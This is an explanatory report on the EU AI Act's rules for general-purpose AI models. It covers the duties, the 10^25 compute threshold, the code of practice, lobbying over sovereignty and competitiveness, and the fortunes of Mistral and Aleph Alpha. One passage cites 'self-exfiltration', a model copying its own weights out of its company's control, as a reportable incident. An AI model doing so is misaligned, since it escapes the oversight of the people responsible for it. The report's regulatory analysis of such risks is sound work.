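# How sovereignty and competitiveness arguments changed the European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models

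## What do the European rules for general-purpose AI models require?

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024. Chapter V governs general-purpose AI models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT, which can write, translate, program and do much else. Every company that supplies such a model in the EU has basic duties on documentation and copyright. Companies with the most capable models must also test them for large-scale dangers, reduce those dangers, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to fine companies that breach them.

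Governments and companies disputed these rules before Chapter V existed. Many argued that strict rules would raise costs and leave Europe behind the United States and China, or dependent on their technology. Others answered that binding rules on foreign models are a way for Europe to control the AI it relies on. The dispute most recently led to the AI omnibus, a law amending the Act in the name of simplification, which took effect on 27 July 2026. It gave companies more time to comply with other parts of the Act but did not suspend or defer the duties on general-purpose models, as the law firm Steptoe explained in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* (2026).

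### Which models, and which companies

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality", performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and can become part of many different products. The definition includes no numerical threshold. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 computing operations and it can generate text, speech, or images or video from a text prompt. This threshold is only an indication, so a model trained with 10^24 operations still falls outside the rules if it can only transcribe speech.

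A provider is the company that develops a model, or has someone develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name. A California company that trains a language model and sells online access to customers in Lyon is a provider. The rules apply even if it has no European office, though it must appoint a representative in the EU. Chapter V therefore applies based on where a model is sold rather than where its provider is headquartered, and it binds Mistral in Paris on the same terms as OpenAI in San Francisco. A Dutch start-up that builds a customer-service assistant on the California company's model is a downstream provider, and its own duties concern the assistant.

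The start-up could become a provider itself by changing the model enough. The European Commission sets the threshold at a modification that uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original, and its *General FAQ* describes such modifications as exceptional. Ordinary fine-tuning, meaning further training on a modest amount of specialised data, stays well below this threshold.

### What every provider owes

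Article 53 sets four duties. The wording in the European Commission's *Article 53*, an online text that includes the changes of July 2026, is short:

- The provider keeps technical documentation of the model, covering how it trained and tested the model and what the evaluations found, and hands it to the authorities on request.
- It gives downstream providers enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do, and to meet their own duties under the Act.
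- It adopts a policy for complying with EU copyright law. In particular, it must detect and respect the reservations by which authors and publishers keep their works out of data mining.
- It publishes a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the training content, on a template from the AI Office, the Commission unit in charge of these rules.

Open-source developers get a partial exemption. A company that publishes a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), its architecture and information on its use, under a free licence, is exempt from the first two duties and does not need an EU representative. The Commission does not count a licence as free if it forbids commercial use or requires a separate agreement above a certain number of users. The company must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template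 for the Public Summary of Training Content* explicitly covers open-source providers, since publishing weights reveals little about the training data.

Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so some older models are still in their grace period in December 2026.

### What the most capable models add

The second tier covers models with systemic risk. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the most capable models, could seriously affect the EU market, public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and could spread at scale. The Act's preamble mentions easier access to chemical and biological weapons, offensive hacking, and loss of human control over the model. No open-source exemption applies to models in this tier.

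Article 55, reproduced in full on artificialintelligenceact.eu, adds four duties to those of Article 53. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do harm. It must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level and their sources. It must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. It must also adequately protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattack.

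The article states those duties broadly. It does not specify who should do the testing, so as written, a company could use its own staff. It also sets no level at which a risk becomes unacceptable. The Commission's guidelines fill some of the gaps. They define a model's lifecycle as starting with the large pre-training run, the main phase of training, so work on risk has to begin long before release. They also treat serious security breaches as reportable incidents, including "self-exfiltration", where a model copies its own weights out of the company's control.

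### The 10^25 line

Whether a model belongs in the second tier depends on whether it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because a model's specifications are not enough to determine this, the European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication.

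For a standard language model, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words and word fragments it learns from. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter that training requires for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, and working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more.

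One of the Commission's own examples is a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 36 trillion training tokens:

6 × (1.7 × 10^9) × (36 × 10^12) ≈ 3.7 × 10^23

This clears the 10^23 mark for a general-purpose model but is 27 times too small for the presumption, so its provider has only the duties of Article 53. Now take a hypothetical model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (400 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 3.6 × 10^25

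That is 3.6 times the threshold, so both sets of duties apply. Companies do not publish the inputs for many commercial models, so outsiders have to guess them. In the summer of 2025, Dataconomy listed OpenAI's GPT-4 and o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok-3 among the models above the threshold.

The choice of what to count matters as much as the formula. A provider must include the computation it spent on generating private synthetic data, even for samples it threw away. It may leave out safety testing, failed experiments, and the training of a larger model whose outputs it used to teach a smaller one, a process called distillation. A distilled model can therefore have much of the larger model's ability and still fall below 10^25.

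The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria such as evaluation results and number of users. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, often before training ends, but can seek an exemption by arguing that the model is not among the most advanced. The Commission does not accept good safeguards as grounds for an exemption because, in its view, a model with safeguards still poses the risks that they address. Exemptions could become more important as the most advanced models improve, since a model can exceed 10^25 and still fall well short of the frontier. The Commission can also change the threshold through a delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. Lawmakers arrived at the 10^25 figure during the negotiations of December 2023.

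### Law, code and guidelines

Articles 53 and 55 bind companies but give few instructions. Two further documents supply the detail, and neither is law.

The code of practice turns the duties into concrete steps. Independent experts chosen by the Commission wrote it over four versions. They submitted the last on 10 July 2025 (CADE, *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*). Its 40 measures cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025, *The European Union's AI code of practice*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service). For example, the Act requires a policy that respects copyright reservations, and the code commits signatories to using web crawlers that obey robots.txt, the file that specifies what automated visitors to a website may collect.

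The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 explain which models and companies the rules cover and which exemptions apply. They do not bind anyone outside the Commission, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority. But the Commission has said it will enforce the Act according to its own reading, so a company that ignores the guidelines is relying on winning in court. The template for the training summary, by contrast, is mandatory, as Clifford Chance's *Copyright compliance under the EU AI Act for GPAI model providers* (2025) points out.

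A company that signs the code has an accepted way to show that it complies with the rules. The Commission then focuses on whether the company follows the code, and may count the company's commitments in its favour when setting a fine. A company that signs only some chapters gets these benefits only for those chapters.

A company that signs the code does not gain a presumption of conformity, under which authorities must assume that it complies until they show otherwise. Only harmonised standards, the technical standards that European standards bodies draw up at the Commission's request, can give that presumption, and the code is a stopgap until they exist. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the AI omnibus, describes such codes as having "limited legal effect". The same law removed the Commission's power to give the code general validity across the EU,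 which would have extended it beyond its signatories.

Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that refuse must still comply with the Act. Meta refused, and it has the same duties under Articles 53 and 55 as any signatory. Non-signatories have to prove compliance by other means. The Commission suggests a gap analysis that compares their measures with the code's, and warns them to expect more requests for information and for access to their models.

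### Who writes the rules and who enforces them

The Commission proposes EU laws. The European Parliament, which citizens elect directly, and the Council, where ministers of the 27 member states sit, each amend the proposal. Both must adopt the same text before it becomes law. They usually settle their differences in a trilogue, a closed negotiation between Parliament and Council in which the Commission also takes part. Governments that want to influence these talks often circulate a non-paper, an unofficial, non-binding position paper that they seldom publish. Much of the argument over general-purpose models took place in trilogues and non-papers, so leaks are an important part of the record.

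The Commission alone enforces the rules for general-purpose models, through its AI Office, whereas national authorities supervise most other uses of AI. A board of member-state representatives advises the Commission, and a scientific panel can alert it to dangerous models. The AI Office can demand information, evaluate a model itself, require a provider to reduce risks, and have a model recalled from the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. When these powers took effect, Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) called Brussels the world's top AI regulator, but whether that is accurate depends on how the AI Office uses its powers.

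### From proposal to enforcement

- **21 April 2021:** The Commission proposes the AI Act.
- **6 December 2022:** The Council adopts its negotiating position.
- **14 June 2023:** Parliament adopts its position, with duties for "foundation models", the term of the time.
- **8 December 2023:** Negotiators reach a political deal in trilogue.
- **1 August 2024:** The AI Act enters into force.
- **November 2024 to March 2025:** The experts publish three drafts of the code of practice.
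- **10 July 2025:** The experts submit the final code.
- **18 July 2025:** The Commission publishes its guidelines.
- **1 August 2025:** The AI Office and the board of member states publish their assessment of the code.
- **2 August 2025:** The duties on general-purpose models begin to apply.
- **19 November 2025:** The Commission proposes the AI omnibus.
- **13 May 2026:** Member states' ambassadors confirm the compromise text, as recorded in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026).
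- **8 July 2026:** Parliament and Council sign the AI omnibus.
- **27 July 2026:** The AI omnibus enters into force.
- **2 August 2026:** The Commission's enforcement powers over models begin.

In this report, a duty *weakened* if companies now have to do less than an earlier text required, *survived* if they have to do about the same, and *shifted* if it moved to another document, actor or date. For example, the AI omnibus shifted the duties for high-risk AI systems, a separate part of the Act, when it postponed one group of them from August 2026 to December 2027 and the other from August 2027 to August 2028. A duty can shift and weaken at once, for instance when it moves from a binding law into a voluntary code with its wording intact. The classification also depends on which earlier text is used for comparison, because a duty that looks unchanged from the Act of 2024 may look much weaker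 than what Parliament wanted in 2023.

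## What are the sovereignty and competitiveness arguments, and do they hold up?

Opponents of strict rules for general-purpose models have mainly argued that compliance costs hurt small European developers most, that the law should regulate uses of AI rather than the models themselves, and that Europe needs its own models. Supporters of strict rules also appeal to sovereignty, but they mean power over the American companies whose models Europeans already use. Much of the disagreement is about how expensive compliance is and what has held European developers back.

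### Fixed costs and small challengers

The competitiveness argument usually runs like this:

1. Documenting and testing a model costs a small provider about as much as a large one.
2. European providers are smaller than their American rivals.
3. The same duties therefore take a larger share of a European budget, and money and talent go elsewhere.
4. So strict rules leave Europe further behind.

Cédric O, France's former digital minister and a co-founding adviser to the Paris company Mistral, wrote in 2023 that the duties then planned for foundation models would "de facto" prohibit European language models, according to *Byte by byte*. That account comes from Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. O also helped start an open letter in which 150 European companies warned of "disproportionate compliance costs" and a productivity gap with the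 United States. The other initiators were the chairman of Airbus and a partner in a venture fund, so the complaint came from customers and investors as well as developers.

Trade associations made the same case. DIGITALEUROPE warned that the EU could fall further behind the United States and China, according to *Innovation or irrelevance*, by the Dutch research group SOMO. In spring 2025 the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, used the argument against the draft code of practice. In *How to Finalise the GPAI Code*, a post on its Disruptive Competition Project blog, the association objected that measures going beyond the Act would put companies that signed the code at a disadvantage to those that did not.

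Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, gave the argument its most influential form in *The future of European competitiveness*, a report he wrote for the Commission in September 2024. He counted about 100 EU laws on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks, and he listed the AI Act among the burdens on European developers. But he also blamed scarce risk capital, fragmented national markets and expensive energy, and he called for €750 billion to €800 billion of extra investment a year. In September 2025 he asked the EU to pause the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, but not its duties on general-purpose models, which had begun to apply the month before.

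If fixed costs fall hardest on challengers, strict rules should protect the largest companies from competition, which makes the argument an odd one for Google or Microsoft to support. Yet both lobbied against the duties planned in 2023. Microsoft wanted to remove references to independent experts, and both companies wanted to drop the disclosure of copyrighted training material, according to papers Corporate Europe Observatory obtained from the Swedish government. Outside scrutiny and lawsuits over training data also burden large companies, perhaps more than small ones. The start-ups may still be right about their own budgets, but the largest companies' opposition is not evidence that they are.

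### Rules for uses, not for technology

In March 2023 Microsoft urged the Commission to regulate risky applications rather than the technology behind them, according to meeting minutes that Corporate Europe Observatory obtained. OpenAI had made the same argument shortly before ChatGPT was released, and France, Germany and Italy adopted a version of it in their non-paper that November. The reasoning is that a language model can draft a wedding speech or rank job applicants, and only the second use threatens anyone's rights. The company that sells the ranking tool knows its purpose and the model's developer may not, so the duties should fall on the seller.

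This is a good argument for harms that depend on context, and the AI Act largely follows it in its rules for high-risk systems. It works less well for the dangers that Chapter V targets. A model capable of helping someone build a biological weapon or break into a hospital network can do so before anyone builds a product on it. A downstream provider is also badly placed to fix such a problem, since it usually cannot see the training data or retrain the model.

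In October 2023, Google asked negotiators to reject a special tier for advanced foundation models, arguing that it was like regulating the details of how a car is built instead of crash-testing it. This is a fair objection to the compute threshold, which measures an input to production, but a poor one to Article 55, which requires model providers to do something similar to the crash tests that carmakers run before they sell their cars.

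### Models of Europe's own

The sovereignty argument for lighter rules is that Europe should not depend on foreign models as AI becomes part of administration, industry and defence. A foreign owner can raise the price of a model, change it or withdraw it, and a foreign government can order the owner to do so. According to this argument, only European models would end that exposure, and strict rules would stop Europeans from building them. Robert Habeck, then Germany's economy minister, told French, Italian and German officials and business representatives in 2023 that Europe's future competitiveness depended crucially on developing AI in Europe. The French government hoped Mistral would build a European ChatGPT.

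Most of the sovereignty argument is plausible, but its last step, from dependence on American models to lighter rules, does not follow. That dependence is an equally good reason for public data centres, government contracts or investment funds. It is a reason for lighter rules only if the rules seriously hinder European developers. The sovereignty argument therefore relies on the cost argument and is no stronger than the evidence on cost.

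"Sovereignty" is also ambiguous. Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* (2026) defines it as a customer's control over its data, its models, its computing power and the systems it runs. A bank in Frankfurt could get most of that control by running an open-weight Chinese model on its own servers. A minister who worries about foreign pressure is concerned instead with where the developer is based and who can give it orders. In a 2024 article on EU AI sovereignty, the political scientist Daniel Mügge asked for whom, to what end and to whose benefit Europe pursues it. What benefits a European AI company may not benefit European citizens or the many European firms that buy AI.

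### Rules as leverage

Supporters of binding rules also cite Europe's dependence on American models, but as a reason to regulate them. Europeans will use these models for years, whatever happens to Mistral. The EU cannot direct the companies that make them, but it can make binding duties a condition of selling to some 450 million people. A voluntary pledge would give the EU much less to enforce.

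The argument also concerns European business. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, expected in 2023 that Europe's future lay in "European applications built on top of American foundation models". If he was right, most European AI companies are downstream providers, and duties on model makers help them. One evaluation by the company that trained a model can replace many partial evaluations by its customers. Article 53 also gives those customers a right to information that a small firm would struggle to obtain by negotiating with OpenAI.

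Civil society groups still argue this way. In November 2026 The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, with two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, urged EU leaders to enforce the rules for frontier models in full. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, they argued that this would benefit European companies. The signatories also admitted a weakness in their case. The most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves, so they asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations. Without that capacity, the EU has much less leverage than the law appears to give it.

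Companies can also leave, or threaten to. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that the company would stop operating in the EU if it could not comply, and later withdrew the threat. The EU's leverage over American companies also does not end its dependence on them, because it can require a company to test its model but not to keep selling it. Europe could sensibly want both its own models and firm rules for everyone else's, since the two aims conflict only if the rules prevent European models from existing.

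### What compliance costs

The best-known figure comes from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. It estimated in 2021 that the AI Act would cost the EU economy €31 billion over five years and cut AI investment by almost 20%. The center belongs to the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, whose supporters include Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. The foundation told SOMO that its conclusions would be the same without that money.

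The estimate has problems regardless of who paid for it. It covers the whole Act as the Commission first proposed it, more than two years before negotiators agreed on Chapter V, so it includes no costs for general-purpose models. Researchers at the Centre for European Policy Studies, who had worked on the cost study behind it, also objected to how the estimate used their numbers. Their highest figure applied only to high-risk systems at companies that would otherwise do none of the required work. The estimated total of €31 billion over five years is about €6 billion a year, or less than 0.05% of the EU's annual output.

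The Commission, which paid for that cost study, used it to produce a much smaller estimate. In its 2021 proposal, it estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a high-risk system priced at about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. Together, these costs are 5% to 9% of the system's price. But this estimate also leaves out general-purpose models, and the cost of compliance for a high-risk system such as a recruitment tool is a poor guide to the cost of testing a frontier model for dangerous capabilities.

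A rough calculation at least shows what the answer depends on. Suppose, using invented but not extravagant numbers, that a provider in the top tier employs ten compliance specialists at €200,000 each and spends €1 million on outside testers, for a total of €3 million a year. Mistral trained its newest flagship, Large 4, on 4,000 Nvidia chips for about two months, according to *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026). That is about 5.8 million chip-hours, which would cost about €14 million at an assumed €2.50 an hour.

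| Budget | Size | €3 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Large 4's main training run (estimate) | €14 million | 21% |
| Mistral's first funding round, 2023 | €105 million | 3% |
| A large rival's training run (hypothetical) | €1 billion | 0.3% |
| Mistral's funding round, September 2026 | €3 billion | 0.1% |

The share in the first row is high because it counts only the main training run, which is a small part of what a model costs. Mistral's science team has about 300 people, who cost €60 million a year at the same assumed salary. Adding that to the cost of the training run lowers the share to 4%. Some of the compliance work would also happen without a law. Mistral planned about three weeks of testing with developers, security specialists and government authorities before it published Large 4's weights, and it measured how often the model refused malicious hacking requests. Customers in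 banking and defence would probably ask for such tests anyway.

The cost argument is right that the same €3 million burdens a small provider more than a large one. It is much less convincing that the burden is large, at least for a company that can afford to train a model above the threshold. Even a €30 million compliance bill would be only 1% of Mistral's latest funding round.

For smaller companies, the law now does much of what the critics wanted. Mistral's first model, in September 2023, had 7 billion parameters, according to Contrary Research, which profiles technology companies for investors. At six operations per parameter per token, Mistral would have needed to train it on about 240 trillion tokens to reach the threshold of 10^25 operations. That is more than six times the 36 trillion tokens in the Commission's example. The provider of such a model has only the basic duties of Article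 53, and fewer if the model is open source. O, however, was attacking an earlier text that had no compute threshold.

The threshold may protect fewer small companies over time, because as computing gets cheaper, a fixed number reaches companies with smaller budgets. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Jack Clark (2024), a co-founder of the American developer Anthropic, associated 10^25 operations with a training run of roughly $10 million and predicted that the EU would end up regulating far more companies than it expected. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported that by April 2026 observers expected tens of models to cross the threshold within months, and national governments were asking for it to be updated.

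The industry has a better complaint about uncertainty, which budgets also leave out. The trade association objected on its blog in 2025 that companies could not judge the draft code without the Commission's guidelines and the template for training summaries. The guidelines came out only fifteen days before the duties began to apply. A company with a large legal department can prepare for several possible readings of a law, but a start-up probably has to pick one and risk being wrong.

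### What became of Mistral

In 2023 Mistral and the German company Aleph Alpha were the two start-ups that lighter rules were supposed to help. What happened to them later is the closest thing to a test of the argument.

Mistral had 18 employees in late 2023. In September 2026 it raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion, in what it called the largest equity round ever completed by a European technology company. Samsung led the round, and one of the co-leads was the Scaleup Europe Fund. The Swedish firm EQT manages the fund, which *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes as the European Commission's. The Commission therefore has a financial interest in one of the companies it supervises as the only enforcer of Chapter V.

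Mistral, Europe's leading developer, has raised much of its money outside Europe. Its founders came from Google and Meta, and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was a major early investor. The 2026 round included the American investors Andreessen Horowitz, General Catalyst, Lightspeed, BlackRock and Nvidia. It also included European investors such as the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML, BNP Paribas and the state of Luxembourg. This list of investors does not show who controls the votes.

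These ties caused a scandal early on. In February 2024, less than three months after negotiators had settled the AI Act, Microsoft announced that it would offer Mistral's models through its cloud service and invest €15 million in the company, convertible into shares. Members of the European Parliament who had heard for months that lighter rules would protect an independent European alternative were furious, and some asked for an investigation. The investment was small, about 0.5% of what Mistral raised in 2026. Distribution mattered more, because a start-up that wants business customers needs a cloud platform, and American companies own the largest ones. The deal shows that a European developer can win lighter rules and still depend on an American company to reach its customers, though it does not prove that Mistral had argued in bad faith in 2023.

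Mistral's models have meanwhile grown into the Act's top tier. The research group Epoch AI estimates training compute from a model's size and data, or from the number of chips and how long they ran. It put Mistral Large 2, released in 2024, above 10^25 operations, according to a legal briefing on Lexis+. The same method gives a rough figure for Large 4. A Blackwell chip can perform about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second at a common precision for training, and two months is about 5.2 million seconds:

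4,000 × (2.5 × 10^15) × (5.2 × 10^6) ≈ 5.2 × 10^25

Real training runs often achieve 20% to 40% of that theoretical maximum, which gives 1.0 to 2.1 × 10^25. Large 4's size gives a second estimate. The model has a trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion for each token, and the formula counts only those. Mistral would have crossed the threshold by training it on about 34 trillion tokens, a normal amount for a large model today. Reinforcement learning, the later phase in which a model improves by trial and error, adds more computation. Large 4 is therefore probably above the threshold, though not by much.

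If so, publishing the weights does not exempt Mistral. Large 2 has until August 2027 to comply, but Large 4, which came out in October 2026, has no grace period. Mistral also signed the code of practice, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Mistral's adviser had warned that the law would prohibit European language models, but the company now sells one that probably falls under the law's strictest duties.

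### What became of Aleph Alpha

Aleph Alpha also signed the code, but by then it had stopped developing frontier models. The Heidelberg company announced $500 million in funding in late 2023. *Cohere合并Aleph Alpha角逐企业安全可信AI市场* (2026), from the financial site 中财网, reports that the company's revenue that year was below €1 million and that it later switched from frontier models to software that helps organisations use AI. In September 2024 its founder, Jonas Andrulis, told Bloomberg that having a European language model was not enough to make a business. The model it had published that summer had about 7 billion parameters, so it was as far below the threshold as Mistral's first model.

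In September 2026 the German developer Aleph Alpha agreed to combine with Cohere, a larger Canadian developer. The new company will keep Cohere's name and have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin. Both sides call it a merger, but a source told the Canadian news site BetaKit in April that Cohere was buying Aleph Alpha (*Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha*, 2026). The companies still needed regulators' approval and expected to close the deal by the end of the year. The German retail group Schwarz, an Aleph Alpha shareholder, promised €500 million and will supply computing power through its cloud business. By late October Cohere was seeking C$7 billion at a valuation of C$35.7 billion, with Canada and Nvidia among its backers (Dina, *'Frontier fatalism'*, 2026). That would make Cohere worth about as much as Mistral.

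Cohere (2026) presents the result as "transatlantic sovereign AI", with special governance safeguards. This may be good enough for a German ministry that wants its data to stay in Germany. But it is a strange outcome for anyone who argued in 2023 that Germany needed a national champion, since the company will be partly controlled from Toronto.

### Regulation, capital or computing power

Regulation explains little of the difference between Aleph Alpha and Mistral, because both faced the same law. The timing also fits poorly. Aleph Alpha gave up frontier models about a year before the duties on general-purpose models began to apply, and Mistral completed its record funding round a month after the Commission gained the power to fine it. Investors could have reacted to the law in advance, but that should have hurt Mistral too.

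The AI Act also does little to explain why both fell behind the best American developers, who have to meet the same duties to sell in Europe. Mistral published results from blind comparisons of coding answers in which Large 4 beat leading Chinese models with published weights, but graders preferred Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to Large 4 in 78% of cases. An American company can spread its compliance costs over more customers and release a model at home first, but these advantages seem unlikely to produce a gap this large.

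Capital and computing power fit the evidence better, and they are hard to separate because capital buys computing power. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, said in February 2024 that he wanted Mistral to be the most capital-efficient AI company in the world. By 2026 Mistral was raising billions, partly to buy more computing capacity, and its chief scientist told Franzen that he expected the models to improve as that capacity grew. Aleph Alpha's partner gets both money and computing power from Schwarz. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, reached a similar conclusion about European technology in general in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024). She blames shallow capital markets, a fragmented single market, harsh bankruptcy laws and Europe's failure to attract foreign talent more than she blames digital regulation.

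Two companies are a small sample, though. More importantly, Mistral succeeded under the rules that emerged after O and others had attacked the original text, so the original might still have hurt a company of 18 people. Mistral's success also doesn't show whether the rules kept other start-ups from being founded. But it does disprove the stronger claim that the binding duties the EU finally adopted for the most capable models make it impossible for a European developer to succeed.

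### The argument in late 2026

The Commission now pursues sovereignty mostly by spending and building. In June 2026 it presented a technology sovereignty package (Le Maistre, 2026, *EC bigs up its tech sovereignty ‘package’*) that aims to strengthen Europe's capacity in chips, AI, cloud computing and open-source software (Aldane, *European Commission tables tech sovereignty package for AI, cloud and opensource*). These measures address the shortages that held back Mistral and Aleph Alpha more directly than changing Chapter V would.

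The competitiveness argument has also shifted from building models to using them. On 30 November 2026, Jim Hagemann Snabe, the Commission's special envoy and the chairman of Siemens, gave Commission president Ursula von der Leyen a blueprint for the Industrial AI Strategy that the Commission is preparing. The blueprint is not binding and aims to speed up the use of AI in key industries by 2030, according to The News International's *EU unveils ‘industrial AI blueprint’ to lead global race* (2026). Snabe said Europe has 12 to 18 months to catch up with the United States and China, and asked for simpler rules, faster certification and more investment, Euronews reported in *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026). Bracy's *The EU's push to lead in AI robotics gains steam* quotes von der Leyen as saying at the handover that AI could help Europe close its competitiveness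 gap.

This version of the argument gives Europe less reason to relax the duties on model makers, because a factory that runs on someone else's model benefits when the provider has to document the model, test it and report serious incidents. The request for faster certification also concerns other parts of EU law. Makers of some AI-controlled machines need a certificate before they can sell them, but Chapter V requires none for general-purpose models, so faster certification would help Siemens without affecting OpenAI.

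## What did European lawmakers first plan to require of these models?

Cédric O and 150 companies attacked Parliament's version of the rules in 2023. The Commission's proposal of 21 April 2021 had no duties for general-purpose models, and the Council's position of December 2022 left the Commission to work them out later. In June 2023 Parliament became the first institution to write such duties into the law itself. Its list is the best baseline for judging what was weakened afterwards, although its members had already softened or dropped some duties while drafting it.

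### A law about purposes

The Commission's proposal classified AI systems by intended purpose, so software for ranking job applicants was high-risk and a spam filter was not. *Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a summary by the consultancy Management Solutions, pointed out that this approach followed EU product-safety law, under which a manufacturer declares what a product is for and then shows that it is safe for that use. The maker of a model that can translate, summarise and write code has no single purpose to declare, so the proposal placed almost no duties on it. The duties fell on whoever turned the model into a high-risk product. In the preamble, the Commission merely asked suppliers of "pre-trained models and data" to cooperate "as appropriate" with such companies.

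The gap may exist because few Europeans used general-purpose models directly in the spring of 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Worries about competitiveness do not seem to explain it. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* mentions "key competitive advantages" for European companies, but as a benefit of AI in general.

### The Council's changing texts

The Commission had not addressed general-purpose systems. Slovenia, which held the rotating presidency of the Council of the European Union and so drafted its compromise texts, proposed explicitly exempting them. Under its draft of 29 November 2021, selling a general-purpose system would not trigger any of the Act's requirements, because such a system has no intended purpose. At the time, the term covered much more than chatbots. The recital reproduced in Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI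 from scope* (2021) lists speech recognition and translation among its examples.

France reversed this on 13 May 2022. Its draft, the Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022), covered any general-purpose system that might be used for a high-risk purpose. Providers would have to meet most of the requirements for high-risk systems: risk management, data governance, technical documentation, instructions for users, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. France left out automatic logging and human oversight, which depend more on the finished product. Providers would check their own compliance and keep the documentation for ten years.

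The French draft also had generous exceptions. The requirements did not apply to small and medium-sized companies, which would probably have included Mistral at its 2023 size. A larger company could avoid them by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions, provided that it did so in good faith and had no sufficient reason to expect misuse. OpenAI would have had trouble meeting that condition once millions of people were using ChatGPT for all kinds of purposes.

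Ministers adopted the Council's position on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT came out. The rules for high-risk systems would no longer apply directly to general-purpose systems. Instead, after a detailed impact assessment, an implementing act would specify how to apply them, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *A new approach to regulating AI* (2022). An implementing act is a detailed measure that the Commission adopts, under national governments' supervision, using powers in an existing law. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations* reported that earlier drafts by the Czech presidency had already contained this provision, so ChatGPT was not the reason for the delay.

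Corporate Europe Observatory's *The lobbying ghost in the machine* attributes the postponement to lobbying by American technology companies, with a late push from the US government. The delay suited the companies, but governments also had a practical reason to wait, because the requirements had been written for finished products and general-purpose models were not finished products. The competitiveness argument was still quite general at this stage. BusinessEurope (2022), the main federation of European employers, praised several of the Council's choices but warned that the Act as a whole would limit Europe's use of AI when Europe had to be "geopolitically strong".

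### Should ChatGPT count as high-risk?

By March 2023, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, the members who led Parliament's work on the Act, were proposing a simpler rule that would treat systems that produce complex texts without human oversight as high-risk. Axel Voss, a German conservative, objected that this "would make numerous activities high-risk that are not risky at all". His objection was reasonable, because a chatbot's provider would still have had no particular purpose to assess.

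Within weeks the negotiators were working on a separate regime. Corporate Europe Observatory treats the change as a lobbying success, and the timing fits, since companies lobbied members most intensively that March. But Voss's objection was strong enough to persuade people on its own, and the new regime was demanding. Civil society groups were still disappointed. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, said that Parliament's final position covered general-purpose systems only "to a limited extent".

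### Article 28b, duty by duty

Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the lawyers' network GALA (2023). The new Article 28b set duties for foundation models, defined as models "trained on broad data at scale", designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. The legal blog Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* (2023) called these duties perhaps the most significant change from the Commission's and Council's texts.

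The article had no compute threshold and no exemption for small companies or open-source models. A start-up with no duties under the French draft of 2022 would now have had the same duties as Google. This gave Mistral's supporters a real grievance, whether or not the duties amounted to a ban, as they claimed.

#### Risks and outside experts

Providers would have had to identify, reduce and mitigate "reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy" before and throughout development, and to document the risks they could not remove. These requirements covered many more risks than the large-scale dangers that the final Act targets, and they applied to every foundation model. The developer of a modest language model would have had to consider, for example, how people might use it to spread false rumours about an election.

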